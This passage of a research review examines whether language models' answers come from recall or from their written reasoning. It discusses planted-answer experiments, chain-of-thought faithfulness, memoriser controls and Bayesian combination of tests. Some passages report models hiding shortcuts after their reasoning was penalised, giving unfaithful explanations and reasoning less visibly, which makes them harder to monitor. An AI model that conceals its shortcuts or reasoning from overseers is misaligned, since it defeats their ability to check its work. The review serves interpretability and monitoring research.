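One question was where in the cell the Krebs cycle takes place. R1-Qwen-7B originally gave the right answer, the mitochondrial matrix. After the training, it wrote several paragraphs comparing the matrix with the space between the mitochondrion's two membranes, then chose the second, giving as its reason that most of the steps happen there.

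Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model inventing reasons for an answer it had retrieved. They may be right, but the training could instead have given the model a false belief about the Krebs cycle, which it then used as a premise. In that case the written reasoning would have contributed to the answer. The post-hoc explanation rate can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The logits for each answer after every step of the reasoning provide some evidence for their interpretation. When the model gave the planted answer, that answer usually had the higher logit from the first step to the last. When the model gave the original answer, the planted answer's logit started high and fell relative to the original's as the model wrote.

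### When the cue and the memory compete

The researchers also applied both interventions at once, either with the same wrong answer or with two different ones. The table shows the results for 400 questions that were not multiple-choice, as percentages of all questions. The first two models learned to reason by distillation. Wang and colleagues class the other two as trained with reinforcement learning.

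| Model | Cue only | Planted answer only | Both, same answer | Both, different: follows cue | Both, different: follows planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 32.0 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 77.2 | 12.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2 | 9.5 | 43.1 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 14.5 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 9.3 |

The two interventions worked better together than either alone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model becomes more confident when its reasoning and memory agree. But the figures are close to what we'd expect if the interventions acted independently. For R1-Llama-8B, the chance that at least one succeeds would then be 1 − 0.437 × 0.680, or about 70%, and the actual figure was 65%.

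The results are harder to interpret when the cue and the planted answer conflict. R1-Qwen-7B followed the planted answer far more often than the cue, although the cue had been more effective when each was used alone. But on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and logic, the same model followed the cue 76.2% of the time and the planted answer 5.9%. Qwen3-8B followed the cue more often after the memory training than before it, so the training may have made it easier to mislead in general.

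### Subject, size and training

Models resisted both interventions best in mathematics and logic. Wang and colleagues conclude that models work out answers in these subjects in the chain of thought instead of retrieving them. When the researchers made a model answer without reasoning, it gave the planted answer to 97.5% of the mathematics and logic questions, the highest share in any subject. Reasoning at length must therefore have replaced most of the planted answers.

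Larger models from the same family scored lower on all three measures, which the researchers attribute to stronger reasoning. A low R-PSR alone is ambiguous, because a model that ignored its chain of thought would also resist a cue placed there. Low scores on both R-PSR and T-PSR support the researchers' explanation, because a model that ignored its reasoning and relied on memory should have given the planted answer.

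Distilled models scored higher than those trained with reinforcement learning, but the two groups differ in other ways. For a better comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two distilled models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic, then repeated the test in which the cue and the planted answer conflict.

| Model | Follows cue, before → after | Follows planted answer, before → after |
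|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 37.8% → 25.9% | 38.1% → 26.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76.2% → 35.6% | 5.9% → 23.1% |

Reinforcement learning made both models harder to mislead overall, but it didn't shift either one from memory toward reasoning. The planted answer accounted for half of the successful interventions in R1-Llama-8B both before and after training, and its share rose sharply in R1-Qwen-7B.

The researchers also tried FARL, which adds a step to reinforcement learning that makes the model forget specific memorised answers. The added step is meant to stop training from rewarding recall. FARL lowered the planted-answer rate a little further than reinforcement learning alone, to 23.4% in R1-Llama-8B and 20.1% in R1-Qwen-7B. The rate for R1-Qwen-7B was still more than three times the original.

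### The attention heads that predict the winner

Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each attention head to predict whether an intervention would succeed. The most informative heads were in the middle of the network, in layers 12 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B and layers 15 to 20 of R1-Qwen-7B.

They then tested whether these heads affect the answer, using R1-Llama-8B and the mathematics and logic questions. In cases where the model had given the planted answer, they replaced the output of the top 5% of heads with those heads' output in the original model. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

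These effects are large, and the heads clearly matter. The researchers conclude that the heads control the choice between retrieval and reasoning, but the heads could instead carry an answer that has already been chosen. In that case, copying their output from a run that ended in B would produce B whether it came from memory or from reasoning. A stricter test would copy the heads' output from a retrieval run on one question into a run on a different question. If the heads control the choice, the model should switch to its stored answer for the new question, not to the answer from the old one.

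### Whether a planted answer behaves like a learned one

The experiment can reveal how models use memory only if planted answers resemble those learned in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues' checks suggest that the models could give planted answers immediately but could hardly use what they had learned naturally about other subjects without writing first. Without written reasoning, the models gave between 87.5% and 97.5% of the planted answers, depending on the subject. On ordinary questions from subjects outside the training that planted the answers, accuracy was 26% without reasoning, about what guessing among four options would give, and 71% with reasoning.

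The researchers also report that the planted answers persisted when the questions were reworded, which would make them more like real knowledge. But the eleven scores for the reworded questions are identical to those for the original wording, and some, such as 97.5%, aren't possible with the stated sample of 50 questions per subject. The scores for the reworded questions may be a copying error.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared several ways of giving a model a false belief, for instance that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They tested whether the model also used the belief in related tasks, such as writing oven software or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Direct edits to the weights mostly failed this test. Training on 40,000 varied documents from an imaginary world where the claim is true often succeeded, except for claims that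 contradicted basic science or history.

In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reflection also made almost no difference to beliefs implanted through documents. By contrast, the models tested by Wang and colleagues often abandoned their planted answers as they reasoned, probably because a naturally learned answer fits with many other things the model has learned. Writing about the Krebs cycle brings up facts that support the correct answer, the matrix, and conflict with an isolated false one. If so, T-PSR underestimates how strongly ordinary memories affect answers that follow written reasoning.

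Even the best implanted beliefs sometimes differed from real knowledge inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate false claims from true ones, and the probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. An experimenter who wants to imitate natural recall should therefore plant plausible facts through varied documents, not through single answers to single questions.

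### Writing in order to remember

*Thinking to Recall* found that written reasoning can help a model recall facts, so the two aren't always competing explanations for an answer. The researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts was probably not the main reason for the improvement.

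Part of the benefit of reasoning came from having more tokens to compute with. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and very long repetitions eventually made the results worse.

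To measure the effect of the reasoning's content, researchers listed the facts in the model's reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then gave the model this list with reasoning switched off. Over many samples, the list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal straight away, but it could after listing the first nine.

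For single answers, the meaningless text seems to explain most of the improvement. With ordinary reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, so the repeated sentence alone provided about three quarters of the improvement on the first and nearly nine tenths on the second. The related facts helped most with answers the model would otherwise almost never have produced.

On the first set, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions could cause both wrong facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

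This complicates the standard tests. If a tester cut off the list of kings or inserted a false name, the model might well give a different answer. The tester would conclude that the text was a cause of the answer, but nobody can derive the tenth king's name from the first nine. The model used the list to retrieve a stored name. So showing that an answer depends on the text doesn't show that the text contains a derivation.

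### Right answers with no written reasoning

Models can also solve some problems without writing out any reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three distilled models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They cut the reasoning off at every tenth of its length and asked for the answer. With no reasoning, first-try accuracy was about 20% in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

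A model might answer early because it has already written the answer down. The researchers therefore combined accuracy at each cut-off point, a, with the share of correct answers that already appeared in the text, g:

score = average of a × (1 − g) over all cut-off points

If a model is right 60% of the time at some point, and a quarter of those answers are already in the text, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The average rose from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.53 for the largest in English, and from 0.08 to 0.30 in Swahili. On AIME competition problems, it was at most 0.06 in any language, so the models needed their written reasoning much more there.

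Liu and colleagues call this latent reasoning, meaning computation that the model doesn't write out. But memorised answers would also raise the score, and the school problems come from GSM8K, a public benchmark. To check for this, the researchers took the problems that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten tries. They made two new versions of each problem, one with a single number changed so that the old answer should no longer be right, and one that reworded the original. The table gives the results for English.

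| Model size (weights) | Repeats old answer after number change, without → with reasoning | Right after rewording, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% → 25% | 70% → 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% → 16% | 86% → 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% → 20% | 81% → 99% |

The models repeated the old answer in a minority of cases. Memorisation is probably less common than this suggests, because the researchers counted a match if any of ten tries gave the old answer, and about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before. They conclude that the models mostly recomputed the solutions.

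The study doesn't report how often the models gave the correct new answer, which is needed to support that conclusion. A model that had memorised the original solution might give a different wrong answer when it saw an unfamiliar number, and the test would count this as a sign that it hadn't memorised anything. The rewording results don't settle the matter either, since a model can still recall a solution when the problem is reworded.

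The study also compared the largest model with Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Nemotron-32B often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then kept reflecting on it. In those cases, most of the reasoning can't have produced the answer, though it may have helped the model check it.

### Labelling steps as memory or reasoning

Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, tried to make the distinction between recall and reasoning visible in the text by training models to begin each step with a marker for one or the other. If a model were asked whether Mozart could have owned a telephone, for example, recalling the dates of Mozart's death and the telephone's invention would be memory steps, and comparing them would be a reasoning step. The trained models did better on question-answering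 benchmarks.

The labels make an answer easier to check, because a reader can look up the facts and examine the logic separately. But they describe what a step contains, not how the model produced it. A model that has stored the answer 95 could still write out the carrying procedure and label every line as reasoning. It could have learned to do this from training examples that label similar lines the same way.

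Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the labels are true. Training a model to write down relevant facts before using them could improve accuracy just because writing some facts makes related ones easier to retrieve, as in *Thinking to Recall*.

A researcher could test the labels with the method of Wang and colleagues by planting a false answer about the location of the Krebs cycle and checking whether the labels change. If the planted answer was ahead from the first step and the model still labeled its argument for the wrong location as reasoning, the label would be a poor guide to the source of the answer.

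### How often models leave out what drove the answer

Estimates vary widely because studies count different things. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave models no hints and asked them whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models consistently answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% in one commercial model, but 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

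These low rates are compatible with Anthropic's results. Anthropic counted how often models mentioned a hint after it had changed their answer, while the other study counted only contradictions across pairs of ordinary questions. A model that recalled the right answer to both questions and made up its reasons wouldn't contradict itself, so the second method wouldn't detect the made-up reasons.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for omissions more broadly, by changing details of a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as its explanation implies. It found many varied cases of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, and others where the reasoning omitted an important part of the decision.

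A correct answer is weak evidence that the written reasoning produced it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between whether the final answer was correct and how faithful it was to the reasoning. It also found that the answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of it, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

Training can also make omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

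Newer models may also rely less on written reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Cutting the text short would then change fewer answers, and investigators would more often have to look inside the model to find out whether it had recalled an answer or computed it.

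## Checking the tests on models whose process is known

Researchers usually apply their tests to models whose actual process they don't know. If a test suggests that a model recalled the answer to an addition problem, they can't check whether that result is correct. They can first try the test on two systems they built themselves, one that looks up sums in a table and one that adds digit by digit and carries. If the test gives the same result for both, it can't tell recall from inference.

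*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it images of people. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Probes and other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of an untrained neural network with random weights. Untrained networks and probes given only word counts are fairly easy controls for a test to handle. A system that does well at the task by the wrong process is a harder one.

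### Verb classes and pure memorisers

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked whether a language model first learns how individual verbs behave or how whole classes of verbs do. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" often come before "to the" and a recipient ("family"), while verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk" come before "to the" and a destination ("airport"). If a model starts by memorising what follows each verb, individual verbs should separate before the classes do, but if it starts with abstractions, the classes should separate first.

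The researchers took 35 verbs of giving, 36 verbs of motion and real sentences cut off after "to the". They recorded what GPT-2 small predicted as the next word at many points in its training, and averaged the predictions for each verb. They then compared pairs of verbs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

P and Q are the averaged predictions for the two verbs, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. D is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no words in common.

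The two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two further classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", both changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning also tested a simple memoriser, a program that counts which words occur with each verb, and found that individual verbs began to differ before the classes separated. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards forming abstractions.

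Running the test on a memoriser was the right idea, but they tried only one, with one setting. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, simulated a whole range of them. Their simulated verbs each favour 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000. A verb shares some of these words with every other verb and some only with its own class, while the rest are almost unique to it. The learner estimates what follows each verb from that verb's own observations. Nothing it learns about "give" affects "sell", and it has no representation of classes. Its estimate of the probability that a word follows a verb is

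(count + k) / (n + kV)

where count is how often the word has followed the verb, n is the number of words observed after the verb, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The constant k acts like k imaginary sightings of every word, so the learner starts by giving all words the same probability. The larger k is, the less each real observation matters. After one observation, the observed word has a probability of 1.1/101, or about 1.1%, if k is 0.1. If k is 1, its probability is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%.

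The table shows which difference appeared first, as a share of 5,400 runs for each value of k.

| k | Individual verbs first | Classes first | Tie or not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| 1 | 17% | 70% | 13% |

The order switches because the two criteria measure different things. Individual verbs count as different once the average divergence within a class stays above 0.01. Classes count as different once at least 10% of verbs are reliably further from the other class than from their own, however small the distances are. Suppose two verbs of the same class have each occurred once, with different words. Their divergence is about 0.005 if k is 0.1, already half the threshold, but only about 0.0002 if k is 1. Chance differences in the first few observations are therefore enough to cross the threshold when k is small. When k is large, all the divergences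 stay tiny for a long time, but verbs can already be reliably closer to their own class because they share words with it.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also removed chance by using a learner that moves smoothly from equal probabilities to the true ones. The classes came first in 85% of runs. When they made some verbs more common than others, the switch moved to a k of about 3 to 5, so the switch point depends on the data as well as the learner. Jian and Manning's counting program used a k of 0.5, where the simulated learners were almost evenly split, but values from an invented vocabulary don't apply directly to real text.

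A system with no abstractions can produce the differences in the same order, so the order isn't evidence that GPT-2 learns abstractions first, although it may.

### Whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question the distinction itself. A neural network stores its knowledge of "give" across many weights that it also uses for other verbs. Learning what follows "give" includes learning words that also follow "sell" but not "go". On this view, knowledge of the class is part of the knowledge of each verb, and it may make no sense to ask which came first.

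A defender of Jian and Manning could answer that the simulated memorisers differ from GPT-2, because no information passes between verbs in the simulations. In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) found that GPT-2 does share information between similar contexts. He trained the model on an artificial language in which each string consisted of a new token, then X or Y, then A or B. Each new token had its own tendency to lead to A or B, and so did the group of tokens that came before X and the group that came before Y.

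After one pass through the data, GPT-2 treated all the tokens in a group alike, but by the twentieth pass it distinguished between them. Its predictions were most accurate after eleven passes, when they depended on both the group's average and the token's own record, with regression coefficients of 2.88 and 1.41. It relied more on the group when a token was rare. Researchers can therefore measure the two contributions separately, at least in a language designed for the purpose.

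Houghton and Kapatsinski anticipate this reply, arguing that a network may apply what it learned from similar cases because their representations overlap, without representing the class itself. That is plausible, but the defender doesn't need a separate representation of the class. If what GPT-2 learns about "sell" changes its predictions for "give", it isn't a pure memoriser of the kind they simulated. It could still be answering by similarity to stored examples, so this result would rule out one form of recall without establishing that GPT-2 uses a rule.

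Jian and Manning's second experiment gives the defender some further support. They compared the same verbs in two kinds of sentence, like "The person that they sold the land to" and "The person thinks that they sold the land to". Only the second still needs a noun after "to". GPT-2 began to treat the two kinds differently after about 950 training steps for verbs like "speak" and about 1,900 for verbs like "give". Grammatical patterns also appeared in the same sequence in three training runs. The simulations don't cover sentence structure, so they don't yet provide a rival explanation, but Jian and Manning accept that the sequence could reflect how common each construction is.

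A better test would be one where rules and stored examples predict different answers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes one, called partial exposure. Suppose a learner sees that red squares are "daxes", while blue squares and blue circles are not. It then has to classify a red circle. The blue shapes show that shape makes no difference, so a learner that uses the simplest rule will go by colour and call the red circle a dax. A learner that counts shared features will be undecided, because the red circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with the blue circles, which are not daxes.

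*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied this test to transformers. The same model followed the rule when it had learned the examples during training, but went by similarity when the examples were in the prompt. Extra training on sequences that required rules stopped it from relying on similarity.

Researchers can also compare a network's predictions with those a memoriser and a generaliser would make. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) did this with sequences generated by simple random processes. Two of its four reference formulas are used to infer which training process produced the sequence, and the other two estimate probabilities from the sequence itself. Some networks generalised for a while and then moved towards memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025)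 describes a network's behaviour as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. If that description is right, neither label fits the network completely.

### Models compiled from programs

A model with a known process can also serve as a positive control, a case in which a good test should find the process that researchers built in. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know how the resulting model works. One of the programs calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, an MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages these marks.

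Even a compiled model can combine rule-following with recall. When an MLP in such a model converts one category into another, it works as a lookup table. The model follows the program, but it carries out some of the steps by retrieving stored results, as people do when they carry digits in addition. A test for stored steps would be right to detect them, but that result wouldn't be evidence that the answer itself was stored.

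Compiled models are also unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to match compiled ones. They swapped activations between inputs in both models and trained the new model to respond as the compiled one did. They also penalised it if parts outside the intended circuit affected the answer. This produced 86 models with known circuits and more realistic weights.

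Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare five methods of finding circuits. Earlier comparisons had not settled whether one method, ACDC, was better than another, but here it clearly was. A popular fast approximation did badly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used 84 such circuits, with 163 labelled components, to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. These benchmarks test whether methods find the right parts and describe them correctly, but not whether they can tell a recalled answer from a computed one.

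In principle, researchers could compile a table of sums into one model and a program that adds by carrying digits into another, then run a recall test on both. No published study seems to have done this.

### Models with planted facts and rules

Planting information through training gives more realistic controls than compiling, but less certainty about how the model uses that information. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give most training items a label that follows a rule and the rest a random label. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random, but the evaluator keeps a record and can separately measure the error rates for recalling the random labels and for applying the rule to new items.

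With only two possible labels, a random label agrees with the rule half the time, so a learner that knows the rule and has memorised nothing will still get about half the random items right. The wrong sums that Du and colleagues planted avoid this problem because a model can't produce them by adding.

But the way a model retrieves such an answer can still make ablation results misleading. Silencing the attention heads that read the first digits of the two numbers harmed new sums more than memorised ones. Silencing the heads that read the second digits clearly harmed memorised answers but hardly affected new sums. The model used some of the same neurons for adding and remembering, but someone who saw only these results might conclude that it had a separate system for each.

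In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted text for models to recall, on a larger scale. They trained language models in pairs, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and benchmark questions inserted at random. If a contamination test flags a benchmark for both models in a pair, the test is probably responding to something other than the insertions. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes similar work on finding the neurons that store a text. Researchers could locate these neurons, but removing them often damaged the model's memory of other texts.

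A method may also succeed only because of the way the researchers planted the information. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of bringing up submarines. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk mostly showed it about equally often. They then used four techniques to look for the quirks in the models' activations. Success varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the type of model. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training, and much harder when a model had learned them by imitating another model.

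A test that detects planted recall may miss natural recall, because a model learns ordinary facts through its normal training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that the altered model should stay about as capable as the original, because a model damaged by the changes is poor evidence of how an undamaged one works.

A few tests of recall have been partly checked in this way. One study checked influence functions against sentences known to matter, with mixed results, and the curvature edit worked well on image classifiers with planted random labels. Ablation was checked earlier, with more awkward results. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared image classifiers trained on true labels with classifiers that had memorised corrupted labels. The memorisers were more sensitive to disturbances in random directions.

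*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) confirmed this for random directions, but found that removing the directions that carried most of the activity did more damage to the networks that hadn't memorised. An investigator could therefore have reached either verdict, depending on which directions they removed. No test appears to have passed a check that covers recall, rule-based inference and first-principles reasoning in a language model.

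### One study with several tests

No single test is reliable enough, so an investigator could state what each explanation predicts and then combine several tests on one task. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing the numbers and the wording of school mathematics problems.

Suppose a model with public training data is asked for 36 + 59 in base twelve, writes out some working and correctly answers 93. It may have recalled 93, applied a rule it already knew for carrying at twelve, or derived that rule from what the digits mean. Before testing, the investigator gives these explanations probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

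The investigator first changes the question to 36 + 58. The correct answer is 92, while repeating the old answer would give 93 and adding in base ten would give 94. The investigator next searches the training data for the original sum, then ablates weights the model rarely uses. Finally, the investigator deletes the written working and makes the model answer the original question immediately.

The model answers 92, the search finds no copy, the model still gives the original answer after the ablation, and it gets the sum wrong without its working. The table shows how likely each result would be under each explanation.

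| Result | Recall | Known rule | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 92 to the edited question | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No copy in the training data | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer survives the ablation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong without written working | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the tests are independent, Bayes's theorem lets the investigator multiply each starting probability by the four numbers below it:

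Recall: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0018

Known rule: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1037

Derivation: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0346

Dividing each by their total gives 1.3% for recall, 74.0% for a known rule and 24.7% for derivation. Recall now looks very unlikely. The odds favoring a known rule over derivation have hardly changed, from 4:1 to 3:1, because those two explanations predict nearly the same results.

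### When the tests share a mistake

The figure of 1.3% is too low if two tests can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the model has memorised a complete base-twelve addition table from a web page whose layout keeps the search from finding it. The model could recall 92 as easily as 93, and the search would find no copy of either sum. Both results would count as evidence against recall, even though the model was recalling the answers.

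Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model that is recalling uses a hidden table of this kind. With the table, the first two results are certain, and without it neither happens. Each result still has a probability of 0.2 under recall, as in the example above, but the probability of getting both is now 0.2 instead of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The total for recall rises from 0.0018 to 0.009, and the final probability of recall rises from 1.3% to 6.1%.

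Together, the two results now favour a known rule over recall by only 0.72 to 0.2, or 3.6 to 1. Multiplying their separate ratios had given 18 to 1. The edited question alone favoured the rule by 4.5 to 1, so the search has added nothing to the case against recall.

Something similar may happen in real studies. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and measured how closely they reproduced the rest. The more closely they reproduced a riddle, the more likely they were to solve the original and the less likely to solve an altered version where the old answer no longer applied. This supports recall as an explanation, and we'd expect two valid tests to agree. But completing a riddle and failing its altered version can both result from the same stored text, so counting them as two independent pieces of evidence may overstate the evidence for recall.

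An investigator could estimate the likelihoods from copies of the model instead of inventing them. The investigator would first remove as much text about base twelve as possible from the training data, then train one copy on sums with their answers, a second on the carrying rule with different worked examples, and a third only on what the digits mean. The investigator would then run all four tests on several hundred sums in each copy to see how often each result occurs. They should record how often all four results occur together, because that frequency accounts for any mistakes the tests share, even if nobody has identified them.

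The third copy matters most for first-principles reasoning. If it can't add in base twelve, there is no known case of derivation to compare with, and the last column of the table remains a guess. If it can, the investigator has to check that the remaining text doesn't contain the rule. Results from planted models depend heavily on how researchers train them, so the copies should come from more than one training method. If recall is 2% with one method and 30% with another, the study should report that range.
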